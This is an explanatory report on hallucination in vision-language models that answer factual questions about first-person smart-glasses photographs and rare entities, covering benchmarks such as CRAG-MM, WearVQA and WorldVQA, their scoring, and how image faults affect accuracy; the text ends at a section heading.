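# Hallucination in vision-language models answering first-person and rare-entity factual questions

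## What does it mean for a model to make up an answer about a picture?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a computer program that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a photograph of a tower, ask when builders finished it, and get back a date. The model usually states the date without any sign of doubt, but the date is sometimes false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for an answer stated as fact that the image or the world does not support.

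Camera glasses let people ask these questions while walking down a street. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, list twelve representative products released between September 2023 and June 2026, most of them with a 12-megapixel camera. The glasses run light processing on their own chips and send heavier work to models in the cloud. The camera takes egocentric, or first-person, photographs, which show the wearer's point of view and which nobody composes. The thing the wearer is asking about is often small, tilted, blurred, badly lit or partly hidden, as Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *CRAG-MM* (2025), a set of test questions built largely on such photographs.

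### From photograph to sentence

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder that processes the image, a large language model that writes the answer, and a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this arrangement in a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the figures for Google's Gemma 3, which cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, making a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that describes what the patch looks like and how it relates to the rest of the picture. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, and the connecting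 network converts the remaining 256 vectors into visual tokens. (A token is the unit a language model works in, normally a word or a piece of one.) LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, makes 576 tokens from a smaller image of 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026).

*SUPERGLASSES* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,422 questions about photographs from three brands of smart glasses, and the photographs average 3,630 by 2,887 pixels. If a system shrinks such a photograph to fit Gemma 3's grid of 256 visual tokens, a book that spans a tenth of the frame's width and height gets the equivalent of two or three tokens, which is very little room for a title in small type. Many systems reduce the problem by splitting a large image into tiles or, like Qwen3-VL, by using more tokens for larger images.

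In the standard design, which *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes as background, the encoder processes only the pixels. The system adds the question afterwards, placing its tokens alongside the visual tokens and passing both to the language model. So the encoder has no signal that the book matters more than the mug next to it. A minority of models drop the encoder and feed the patches almost directly into the language model, which must learn to process images itself. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) predicts that such models will match the standard design at practical training budgets, though much later for tasks that depend on fine visual detail.

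The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For an image I and a question q, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token | I, q) × P(second token | I, q, first token) × …

Each factor depends on the picture, the question, the words so far and the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. The weights hold what researchers call parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in the model itself rather than looked up. The formula doesn't distinguish between words that are read off the cover, remembered or merely likely. A word can score well because it fits the sentence, whatever the patches contain.

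*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an early demonstration, in which a captioning model described a plate of broccoli "and a fork" where there was no fork. A separate model that used only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while one that used only the preceding words had fork as its top prediction. Among the systems compared, those that invented more objects also made errors closer to what the words alone would predict. Those captioners were far simpler than current VLMs, but today's models still generate text word by word.

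### Three kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is invented or distorted content, where the answer describes something the picture does not show. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) divides this into things that are absent, things that are present but wrongly described, misread text and miscounts.

A model makes a different kind of error when it describes a picture well but misidentifies what it shows. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a painting of two bearded men in reddish robes. The model's written reasoning described the painting reasonably well but left out a pair of keys, the traditional sign of Saint Peter. The model identified the painting as Tissot's *The Two Doctors*, when it actually shows Saints Peter and Paul. In another case, an aerial view of a brick campus with a white domed stadium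 was identified as the University of Northern Iowa instead of Syracuse.

Then there is the false fact about the right thing. The model names the painting or the campus correctly and gives the wrong date for it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps this case apart from errors in describing the image, and *Too Late to Recall* (2025) isolates it by experiment: the model must first name the entity, and the researchers discard every question on which it names the wrong one. (An entity is a particular nameable thing, such as a building, a product, a species or a person.)

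Min and colleagues tested four recent models, all of which reason in writing before they answer, on 1,257 questions about entities in pictures. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the entity for a different one. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Multiplying the two averages suggests that the name alone would have corrected about 65% of all the errors, so these models were usually missing the entity's name rather than the fact about it. The exact split may not carry over, because another language model classified the errors and the pictures did not come from smart glasses.

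Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, and treats factuality, meaning agreement with the world, as a separate property. Mickus and colleagues take the image as the source and count any factual claim that the image cannot confirm, but not a hedge such as "it looks like". This definition works for captions but works badly for a question about a book's author, because the correct answer may not appear in the picture and would then count as a hallucination. *INFACT* (2026), a test for models that process video, sorts errors by whether checking them requires the footage or knowledge of the world. Answers to questions about real entities need both checks.

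### One question about a book

One of the question templates in CRAG-MM is "what is the latest book of this book's author?" Suppose a wearer asks this while looking at a table with Andy Weir's novel *The Martian* beside a mug and a second novel.

Jiang and colleagues stress that in photographs taken with smart glasses, the system must find the book in the frame before searching for facts, because the background is large and the question refers only to "this book".

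Next it has to identify the book, from the printed title if that is legible and otherwise from the cover art. A bestseller is fairly easy to identify. A privately printed village history would be harder because it is a long-tail entity, one that few people look up and that rarely appears in training data. *SnapNTell* (Qiu, Madotto and colleagues, 2024) estimates popularity from Wikipedia page views and notes that long-tail entities make up a large share of real-world entities.

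The third step is to find the author. The name may be on the cover, or the model may produce it from parametric knowledge. The system may instead use retrieval, which means fetching documents or records with a search. Answering with their help is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A text search engine has no access to the photograph, so the system must first rewrite "who wrote this book" as a query such as "who wrote *The Martian*". If the system has misidentified the book, even a search that works correctly will return facts about the wrong one.

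The question of the author's latest book is multi-hop, which means that answering it requires combining two or more facts. Here the model must identify the book's author and then that author's newest book. The second fact can change if Weir publishes again after the model's weights are fixed, so it is safest to look the answer up.

Finally, the system needs a rule for when to abstain, which means replying "I don't know" or the equivalent. The case for abstaining gets stronger with each additional stage. If each of the four earlier stages succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the final answer would be right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). But a system that abstains at any sign of uncertainty will also withhold many correct answers.

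The replies in this table are made-up illustrations, with real titles.

| Stage that fails | What happens | What the wearer hears |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the book | The system picks the other novel on the table, Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird* | "*Go Set a Watchman*" |
| Identifying it | The system takes the astronaut on the cover for Kim Stanley Robinson's *Red Mars* | "*The Ministry for the Future*" |
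| Naming the author | The book is right, but the model credits Ray Bradbury, who wrote *The Martian Chronicles* | "*Farewell Summer*" |
| Finding the latest book | The author is right and the information is old | "*Artemis*", from 2017, although *Project Hail Mary* followed in 2021 |
| Deciding whether to answer | The cover is an unreadable blur and the system replies anyway | Any of these titles, with no warning |

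If a model picks the wrong book or misidentifies the right one, it gives a wrong name. If it identifies the book correctly but makes a mistake about the author or the latest title, it states a false fact about that book. Invented content can also start the chain of errors, as when the model misreads the cover and then gives a wrong name.

### Why wrong names and false facts slip past

If the glasses report a bench where there is none, the wearer can look and see the mistake, but looking at *The Martian* won't show that *Artemis* is an outdated answer. Every title in the table is a real book by a real novelist, and a wearer who knew enough to reject one would probably not have needed to ask.

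People miss many errors even when the evidence is in front of them. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, showed 40 volunteers images with short descriptions, some of which contained one false word, and gave them 15 seconds to find it. Five people judged each item. All five caught "cloudless" under a visibly cloudy sky, but only one caught the claim that a boat was made of wood. The median response to the boat item took 2.3 seconds, so most people had barely checked. The final set held 351 false descriptions that nearly everyone caught and 219 that people often missed or found only slowly. All of these claims were about things visible in the picture, so the study did not measure how often people catch a wrong name or a false date. People probably do worse at that, because the volunteers had the evidence on the screen and knew they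 were looking for mistakes.

The wording of an answer gives little help in telling whether it is made up. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that, for text questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and could not use the accompanying explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones. Users of smart glasses may not even have text to reread, since six of the twelve products that Yuan and colleagues list have no display and answer through speakers.

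Better models do not automatically fix this. In a follow-up experiment in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with rewards for correct answers. Its error rate fell from about 50% to 23% on questions about easily spotted falsehoods, but only from 72% to 56% on questions about falsehoods people tend to miss. As a result, the harder-to-spot errors made up a larger share of those that remained.

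### From invented objects to facts about named things

Research on the problem began with captions. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced a measure called CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with the objects human annotators marked in the image. It covered 80 everyday categories, such as bench, fork and dog. On a standard test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions, depending on the model, included an object that was not there. Later tests instead asked models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present.

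Over the same years, researchers also wrote questions that the picture alone could not answer. Early datasets such as OK-VQA (2019) required outside knowledge but mostly used general terms. Qiu and colleagues criticize datasets that accept "Tiger" when the answer is "Siberian Tiger". Their own dataset covers 7,568 specific entities in 22 categories, and annotators removed identifying details from the questions so that nobody could answer without interpreting the image. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes about 1,500 image questions that test visual accuracy and stored knowledge together, and CRAG-MM and SUPERGLASSES use questions about photographs taken with smart glasses.

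Answers that depend on facts outside the picture are harder to grade than descriptions of what it shows. CHAIR needs a list of what is in the picture. To grade an answer about an author's latest book, someone has to identify the book, search for the facts, write down the right answer, and check it again when the author publishes another book.

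## How often do models give false answers to these questions?

The most direct measurement comes from CRAG-MM, a benchmark released in October 2025 by Meta, which makes the Ray-Ban Meta camera glasses. Wang and colleagues collected 7,943 images, 6,248 of them first-person, and paired them with 6,462 single questions and 1,956 conversations. They then tested three commercial systems with web search on part of this dataset. The best of the three, OpenAI's GPT-5, answered 62.7% of the single questions correctly and 30.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. How far these figures can be trusted depends on what the test included and which answers it counted as wrong.

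### How Meta built the test

The finished set has 1,105 egocentric photographs, which contractors took with smart glasses, and 1,695 ordinary public pictures. Some contractors worked from a list of entities, which the researchers had drawn from the top, middle and bottom popularity bands using public traffic figures for each type of entity. Others wore the glasses in daily life and photographed whatever they could imagine asking about. The researchers wanted about 15% of the egocentric photographs to have a defect: low light, blur, a tilt of more than 10 degrees, or a subject that was cut off by the frame or partly hidden (by a finger or a chain-link fence, for example).

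The single questions came from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities, and from the web. For the knowledge-graph questions, the researchers wrote templates such as "what is the brand of this product?", paired them with photographs of suitable entities, and took the answers from the database. This let them write equal numbers of questions for the three popularity bands. For the web questions, annotators looked at a photograph and wrote a question that a wearer might ask and that a search could answer. They then ran a search query that named the thing in the picture and recorded the answer they found. Across the whole set, 21% of the questions concern entities below the most popular band.

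Wang and colleagues sort the single questions into six types. The examples here are paraphrases.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recognition | 462 | Who wrote this book? (The name is on the cover.) |
| Simple knowledge | 2,614 | What does this sofa cost on Amazon? |
| Multi-hop | 928 | What else has the director of this film made? |
| Comparison | 977 | Is this product cheaper on Amazon than in the shop? |
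| Aggregation | 772 | Which of these drinks have no added sugar? |
| Reasoning | 709 | Will this dryer work in Europe? |

A language model created each conversation by extending an opening question into two to six turns. Annotators cut or rewrote any turn that was implausible, too easy or open to dispute, and looked up the answers. The average conversation has 4.9 turns, and some later questions can be answered without the picture.

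The test questions are not a sample of what people ask their glasses. The researchers chose the share of obscure entities and poor photographs, and contractors paid to think up questions may ask different ones from people who want to know the answer. The test is therefore better for comparing systems than for predicting how often a wearer will hear something false.

### How the scoring works

Each reply to a single question counts as correct, wrong or missing, where "missing" means an abstention. The truthfulness score is then

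truthfulness = (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

A system that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 10, scores 30%. One that always abstains scores 0%, and one that is wrong more often than right has a negative score.

A conversation ends early after two failed turns in a row, whether wrong answers or abstentions, on the assumption that a real user would give up by then. The remaining turns count as abstentions. For example, if a system answers the first of five turns correctly, gets the second wrong and abstains on the third, the last two turns score 0 and the conversation's score is (1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0. The final score is the average over all conversations.

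Ending a conversation after two failures in a row can make a weak system seem less prone to false answers. Without search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 25.4% of single questions but on only 13.4% of conversation turns. It failed twice in a row in 88.1% of the conversations, so many turns it might have got wrong never took place.

Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, grades each reply. It receives the question, the reference answer and the first 75 tokens of the reply, and is told to treat the reference answer as correct. Wang and colleagues checked its grades against human labels and report 99.1% accuracy, but abstentions inflate that figure because they are easy to recognise, and GPT-4o recognised all of them. The published precision and recall figures imply that abstentions made up about 86% of the replies in the check. On the rest, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels roughly 91% of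 the time, and only 68.1% of the answers it marked as wrong were wrong.

### Results from 2025

In one set of runs, nine models received only the photograph and the question, so they had to answer from the image and their parametric knowledge. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they were uncertain. GPT-5 Mini did best, answering 37.4% of questions correctly and 19.0% incorrectly. Seven of the nine models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

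In early September 2025, Wang and colleagues queried the three commercial systems, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with web search on and a similar instruction to admit uncertainty. The table gives percentages for these three and for some of the models without search. Its last column, the error rate among attempts, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers attempted.

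| System | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no search | 37.4 | 43.7 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 36.6 | 38.0 | 25.4 | 11.2 | 41.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, no search | 33.3 | 11.0 | 55.7 | −22.4 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5, web search | 62.7 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, web search | 58.2 | 3.1 | 38.7 | 19.5 | 39.9 |
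| Claude Sonnet 4, web search | 45.7 | 5.8 | 48.5 | −2.8 | 51.5 |

When they answered, GPT-5 Mini without search and GPT-5 with search were wrong about equally often, roughly one time in three. GPT-5 Mini had a much smaller share of wrong answers overall because it abstained on 43.7% of the questions, against 6.8% for GPT-5. The two Gemini models show the same pattern, with both wrong on about 40% of the questions they answered. These equal error rates probably understate how much better the larger systems are, since a model that abstains on two questions in five probably skipped many of the hard ones. The table also doesn't separate the effect of web search from the effect of a stronger model.

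The choice of measure matters less among the three commercial systems, because each attempted at least 93% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on slightly more than half of the questions it answered, and would have earned a higher truthfulness score by abstaining every time.

The judge's mistakes shift these figures somewhat. If GPT-4o misjudged GPT-5's answers at the same rates as in the check, the true share of wrong answers would be closer to 27% than 30.5%. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 would hardly change, because its right and wrong answers are about equally common, so right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right roughly cancel out.

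In conversations, which contain simpler questions, GPT-5 got 70.0% of turns right and 26.1% wrong, and 26.9% of its conversations ended early. Gemini was wrong on 30.3% of turns and Claude on 34.6%. The truthfulness scores published for these conversations don't match the shares of right and wrong turns (Gemini's published score is 30.1%, but its shares give 35.9%), so the shares are probably safer to use.

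*CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 itself without search. The researchers started from the roughly 1,900 single-question egocentric items and removed questions that needed no outside knowledge, questions whose answers change over time, and 95 items with other problems, such as a question that did not match its picture. On the remaining 1,149 items, GPT-5 was right 48.9% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL 32B, an open model from Alibaba, 26.2%. The study did not count abstentions separately, so it gives no hallucination rate.

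The same study asked the models to name the thing each question was about, and GPT-5 failed on about 40% of the examples. When the researchers removed the photograph and put the correct name in the question, its accuracy rose to 59.6%. Supplying the name therefore fixed only about a fifth of GPT-5's errors, far below the roughly 65% implied by the experiments of Min and colleagues. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Min and colleagues used ViQuAE, a set built from Wikipedia, which models are likely to have seen in training. CRAG-MM includes questions such as how one electric car's range compares with another's, which a model may be unable to answer even if it can identify both cars.

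### Where the scores drop

Image quality makes the biggest difference. All three commercial systems did worse on poor photographs, with truthfulness falling by as much as 46 points. Dim pictures and partly hidden objects were the hardest, with best scores of 20% and 24%. The competition winners' scores stayed fairly steady across defects.

The scores for individual image defects rest on few examples. CRAG-MM has 124 images with a partly hidden target, and the public test portion used for these results holds about 30% of the data, or fewer than 40 such images. Chance alone could move the truthfulness score for these images by around 30 points in either direction, and the score for dim images by about 20. The general drop on poor photographs is much better supported than the ranking of individual defects.

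Models answer much more truthfully when they can read a printed name or label. When they had to recognise something by its appearance alone, truthfulness fell by up to 37 points. A test with many packages and signs will therefore produce better scores than one with many plants and buildings.

The systems also did worse on less popular entities. Wang and colleagues say this is because such things are harder to recognise and there is less information about them to find. Oh and colleagues provide separate support for the first reason. They compared how often models named an object correctly with the number of views its Wikipedia page received in 2025, and found an average rank correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Popularity therefore matters, but models still misname many popular things.

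Systems had trouble with multi-hop, comparison and aggregation questions, and even with simple-knowledge questions, which ask for only one fact. To find the price of a particular sofa, for example, a system has to identify the exact sofa, and if it picks a similar one, it gives the wrong price.

In conversations, the commercial systems scored up to 22 points lower on questions that depended on earlier turns. The best system averaged 3.2 successful turns out of 4.9.

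These drops can't be added together, because each comparison varies one factor without controlling for the others. If the dim photographs happened to show more obscure things, some of the loss attributed to low light would actually be due to low popularity. The figures of 46, 37 and 22 points are also the largest drops that any system showed, so a typical system lost less.

### What a wrong answer means here

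Wang and colleagues label every wrong answer a hallucination in their results table. The category covers anything "wrong or irrelevant", including invented dates, misread blurry labels, outdated prices and replies that miss the point of the question. Some of these fall outside the usual meaning of hallucination. A false price misinforms the wearer whatever its cause, but someone trying to fix the problem would want to know which kind of error it was, and the published totals do not separate them.

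Some of the questions may be unfair to the models because a person wearing glasses can ask about "this" while looking at something, but the photograph doesn't record where they were looking. Oh and colleagues found questions in which "this car" could have meant any of several cars. They rewrote the ambiguous questions with phrases like "the grey car on the right" and retested the models without search. Accuracy on those questions rose by only 1.8 points on average, so ambiguity explains little of the error.

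The truthfulness score also takes a position on how bad a false answer is. It subtracts exactly as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a correct one. If a wrong answer instead cost c points, a system with probability p of being right would gain on average by answering only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% when c = 1, so answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold rises to 75% when c = 3.

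The choice of c can change the verdict on a system. Over 100 questions, GPT-5 with search scores 62.7 − 30.5c points, which is negative once c passes about 2.06. So if a false answer does a little more than twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the wearer would be better off with glasses that never answered. A c that high seems too harsh for someone idly asking about a building, but a person with diabetes who asks which drinks have no added sugar might well set it higher. GPT-5 could also be told to abstain more often, which would change its shares of both correct and false answers.

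CRAG-MM is also only in English, so its results give no direct evidence about questions in other languages. People who use smart glasses while travelling will often point them at signs and packaging that are not in English.

### Newer tests

CRAG-MM's results for commercial systems date from September 2025. The study by Oh and colleagues appears to be the only later run on its data, and the newest OpenAI model in it is the same GPT-5. Nobody seems to have published CRAG-MM results for the leading models of late 2026. A new run would need some care because some of the reference answers will be out of date, and newer models may have trained on the validation and public test questions, which are online. The limited evidence about newer models comes from other tests.

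The image questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, from Google, allow longer answers. Annotators listed the relevant facts for each question and marked some as essential. A judge model checks whether the response covers the essential facts and whether anything in it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. A response must pass both checks to count as accurate. One model correctly identified a Mexican locomotive but failed because it gave 1945 as the engine's date and 1939 as the model line's, while the reference answer was 1949. Another failed because it put the artist's signature in the wrong place and colour, though it described the mural correctly.

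No system in *The FACTS Leaderboard* answered half of these questions correctly. Accuracy was 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.1% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5, each with a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the three are effectively tied. The judge found contradictions in 35.3% of GPT-5's responses and 41.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Those figures are rough, because human annotators agreed with only 63.4% of the contradictions the judge flagged. The questions also include charts and plain descriptions, so the scores do not measure only knowledge of named things.

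Google DeepMind (2025) reports that models generally scored lowest on the image questions, one of the test's four parts. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on text questions answered from memory rose from 63.2% to 76.4%, but accuracy on image questions did not improve. The published comparison covers models up to late 2025, though Google keeps a live leaderboard and may have added others.

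*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests only the naming step, with 3,500 questions in English and Chinese. The pictures are clear and contain no text that gives away the answer. Answers must be specific, so "dog" counts as wrong for a Bichon Frise. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score in February 2026. It answered 47.4% of the questions correctly and abstained on 0.6%, so it was wrong on the other 52.0%.

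That figure comes from questions selected to be hard, so it doesn't mean the model misnames half of everything it sees. The researchers removed every question that all five of their screening models could answer, along with some of the other easy ones. None of the five could answer 28% of the questions in the final set. The strict rule about detail also means that some answers counted as wrong are not hallucinations but true, vague answers, such as "flower" for a particular species.

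A model can score higher on accuracy and still give more false answers. On WorldVQA, GPT-5.1 got 24.5% of the questions right and 59.2% wrong, and abstained on 16.3%. GPT-5.2 got 28.0% right and 66.6% wrong, and abstained on 5.4%. Both were right on about 29% of the questions they attempted, so GPT-5.2 answered more often but was no more reliable when it did.

The models' confidence scores also gave little warning of false answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked for a score with each answer, Gemini 3 Pro reported at least 95% confidence in over 85% of cases. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the best match between confidence and accuracy, but its average gap was still 37.9 points. Moonshot also wrote the test, so its models' results deserve some caution.

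More recent WorldVQA scores come from Kimi's July 2026 announcement of its K3 model. They are for a variant named ForceAnswer, which, judging by its name, doesn't allow models to abstain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7%, Kimi K3 51.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 39.1%. If it answered every question, Claude Fable 5 gave false answers to 43.3% of them. The top score is about nine points higher than February's, but the two are only loosely comparable because the rules changed. No WorldVQA scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5 seem to be public.

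SimpleVQA is a broader test of short factual questions about images. According to *DeepMMSearch-R1* (2025), it has 2,025 questions on subjects that range from buildings and art to reading text. The latest results are from November 2026 but cover only small models. Min and colleagues tested the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on naming entities. The models scored 43.6% and 44.6% on SimpleVQA, and 17.5% and 20.5% on WorldVQA. The wide gap between two tests of the same skill suggests that the absolute scores depend heavily on which questions the researchers kept.

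Two tests from spring 2026 cover more than naming entities. *M³-VQA* (2026) uses multi-hop questions that each involve several named entities. *WikiVQABench* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions built from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata. Multiple choice makes grading easy, but it is less useful for studying hallucination because a model that picks from a list can't make up a name.

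## What do first-person photographs do to the answers?

All three commercial systems in the CRAG-MM tests did worse on poor-quality photographs. Many of those questions also required facts from outside the picture, so the scores combine failures to see what is in the photograph with failures to know about it. Several other tests come closer to separating the two, either by using only questions about what the photograph shows or by deliberately degrading a clear picture.

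### How glasses take bad pictures

People wearing camera glasses usually just look and ask, without framing the shot, zooming in or retaking a blurred picture as they could with a phone. *WearVQA* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes six common faults in the resulting photographs and traces them to the way people wear the camera. The lens has a wide angle and no zoom, so distant things come out small. Walking or gesturing blurs the picture. Because the camera moves with the head, the picture may be tilted or leave out part of the subject. People also ask questions in dim places, such as under a kitchen sink, and their hands, hair or hat brims get in the way.

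At least one of these faults appears in 54% of the WearVQA photographs. The researchers asked for some poor-quality photographs, but they say the share matches what they see in real use.

A hand in the frame can also help, because it shows which object the wearer means by "this". Without one, a question like "how to fix this?" may refer to several things on a workbench. In CRAG-MM, though, such ambiguity explained little of the error.

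A system could also ask the wearer which object they mean. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025), GPT-4o's clarifying questions were often vague requests for more context, which left the user to explain. A model trained for the task instead suggested a likely meaning for the user to confirm, and volunteers rated its questions clearer.

### How a small object loses its detail

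Suppose a medicine box spans 5% of the width of a photograph that is 3,024 pixels wide, a typical 12-megapixel size. The box is then about 151 pixels wide. If a 15-letter name fills that width, each letter is about ten pixels wide, which is enough to read.

LLaVA-1.5, the older open model whose input is 336 pixels wide, receives much less:

0.05 × 336 ≈ 17 pixels

The encoder's patches are 14 pixels wide, so the box spans little more than one patch and each letter covers about one pixel. The name is already illegible when the image reaches the encoder, so the model can only guess at the brand from colour and rough shape.

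Newer models take in larger images, either whole or as tiles, and some systems crop the picture around the object. The table shows what each method would do for the box, assuming a square photograph, 14-pixel patches and one visual token per patch. (Many real models merge tokens to reduce the count.)

| What the model receives | Width of the box | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph, shrunk to 336 pixels | 17 pixels | 576 |
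| The whole photograph at 1,344 pixels, or as 16 tiles of 336 | 67 pixels | 9,216 |
| A crop one tenth as wide as the photograph, resized to 336 pixels | 168 pixels | 576 |

Cropping to the object gives the best view for the fewest tokens, which is why some systems crop a photograph before searching the web with it. But the system has to locate the right object first. If it crops to a different one, the model can't read the object the question is about.

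None of these methods can restore detail that never reached the model. About 2,100 of the WearVQA pictures measure around 720 by 1,280 pixels. Chang and colleagues say pictures of this size are fairly easy to send to a server over wifi. The medicine box would be 36 pixels wide in such a picture, with between two and three pixels per letter, no matter how many tiles the model used.

### Reading text takes more pixels than recognising a scene

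Another team at Meta (Ramachandran, Arun and colleagues, 2026), in *GLIMPSE*, ran a text-recognition program on video at three resolutions. It recognised 89.0% of words at 12 megapixels, 56.4% at 5 and 19.8% at 3. These scores are for the text-recognition program, not a VLM's answers. *GLIMPSE* also states that understanding a scene's objects and layout still works at much lower resolution, but reports no separate measurement of that.

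One system uses camera glasses that send low-resolution video to a server at two frames a second. Meanwhile, a small model on the glasses detects text and anything the wearer is holding or pointing at, crops that region from the full 12-megapixel frame, and transcribes the words there. The server's model then receives the video and the transcribed words together.

The team tested this on 208 questions about text in 112 videos. Sending full-resolution video at 30 frames a second gave 74% accuracy, and sending 3-megapixel video at two frames a second gave 41%. Adding the words from the crops to the low-resolution video brought accuracy back to 72% and used about half the power of full-resolution streaming. This recovery suggests that unreadable text, rather than the lower frame rate, caused most of the loss. Every question was about text, so the results provide little evidence about recognising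 a plant or a building.

A resolution test in WearVQA gave mixed results. Chang and colleagues gave four models 413 pictures at 960 by 1,280 pixels and again at 1,536 by 2,048. At the larger size, accuracy rose from 34.9% to 42.4% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and by about four points for Llama 4 Maverick, but fell by about two points for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. Both sizes may have been too coarse for small print, since the GLIMPSE text reader recognised only one word in five in the same 3-megapixel format as the larger pictures. A two-point drop is also a difference of only eight or nine answers on 413 questions.

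### How much each fault costs

WearVQA has 2,520 questions that a person can answer from the picture and common sense. "What is the price on the label?" qualifies, but a question about whether the product is cheaper on Amazon does not. This rule doesn't completely separate perception from factual knowledge, because "What type of flower am I holding?" also qualifies, and answering it requires knowing the names of flowers.

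The ten main models answered between 24% and 52% of the public test questions correctly. GPT-4o did best, and the newer GPT-4.1 reached 53% in a separate run. A wearer would see higher accuracy, because the researchers removed every question that all the main models got right. Some of the wrong answers are not hallucinations, since the scoring also counts "I don't know", irrelevant detail and phrases like "the image shows" as wrong.

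The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four best models. (The published breakdown by fault has the heading "errors", but its figures match the accuracies given elsewhere in the paper.)

| Photographs | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 58.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 45.9 |
| Any fault | 45.5 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 39.3 |
| Low light | 58.5 | 49.5 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
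| Subject cut off | 50.2 | 43.0 | 44.2 | 46.0 |
| Blurred | 46.3 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| Rotated | 43.1 | 43.4 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| Partly hidden | 41.8 | 35.2 | 34.1 | 36.6 |
| Subject too small | 30.9 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 29.6 |

Small subjects hurt all four models' answers the most, as expected from the medicine box calculation. Low light hardly mattered in WearVQA, although dim pictures were among the hardest in CRAG-MM. Chang and colleagues suggest that in the dark the main subject is often the only thing lit, so the picture has fewer distracting details. The questions also differ, since CRAG-MM often requires the exact name of an object, while many WearVQA questions are about how to use something or how many there are. In addition, CRAG-MM's figure for dim pictures is based on few examples.

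Poor photographs explain only part of the errors. GPT-4o was wrong on 41.5% of questions about faultless photographs and 48.5% of all questions, so if every photograph had been faultless, its errors would have fallen by about a seventh. The kind of question mattered more. GPT-4o correctly answered 69.4% of questions about how to use something, but only 38.5% of counting questions and 30.5% of those that needed arithmetic.

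Image quality matters much more when the task is to name a product exactly. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind people. These photographs did not come from smart glasses, but they have many of the same faults. The researchers kept only products they could identify themselves, and they counted an answer as correct only if it included the brand and the variety. GPT-4.1 named 98.5% of the products in clear photographs and 74.9% in faulty ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95.7% to 71.7%, and Meta's open model Llama 3.2 90B from 86.1% to 44.1%.

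GPT-4.1 scored 89.1% on pictures that were only rotated, 83.6% on those that were only badly framed and 78.3% on those that were only blurred. It scored 57.3% on pictures that were both blurred and rotated. The clear and faulty photographs show different products, so the comparison isn't exact. But a model that names nearly every product in a clear photograph could probably name most of the products in the faulty ones if they were photographed clearly.

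### Filling in what the camera missed

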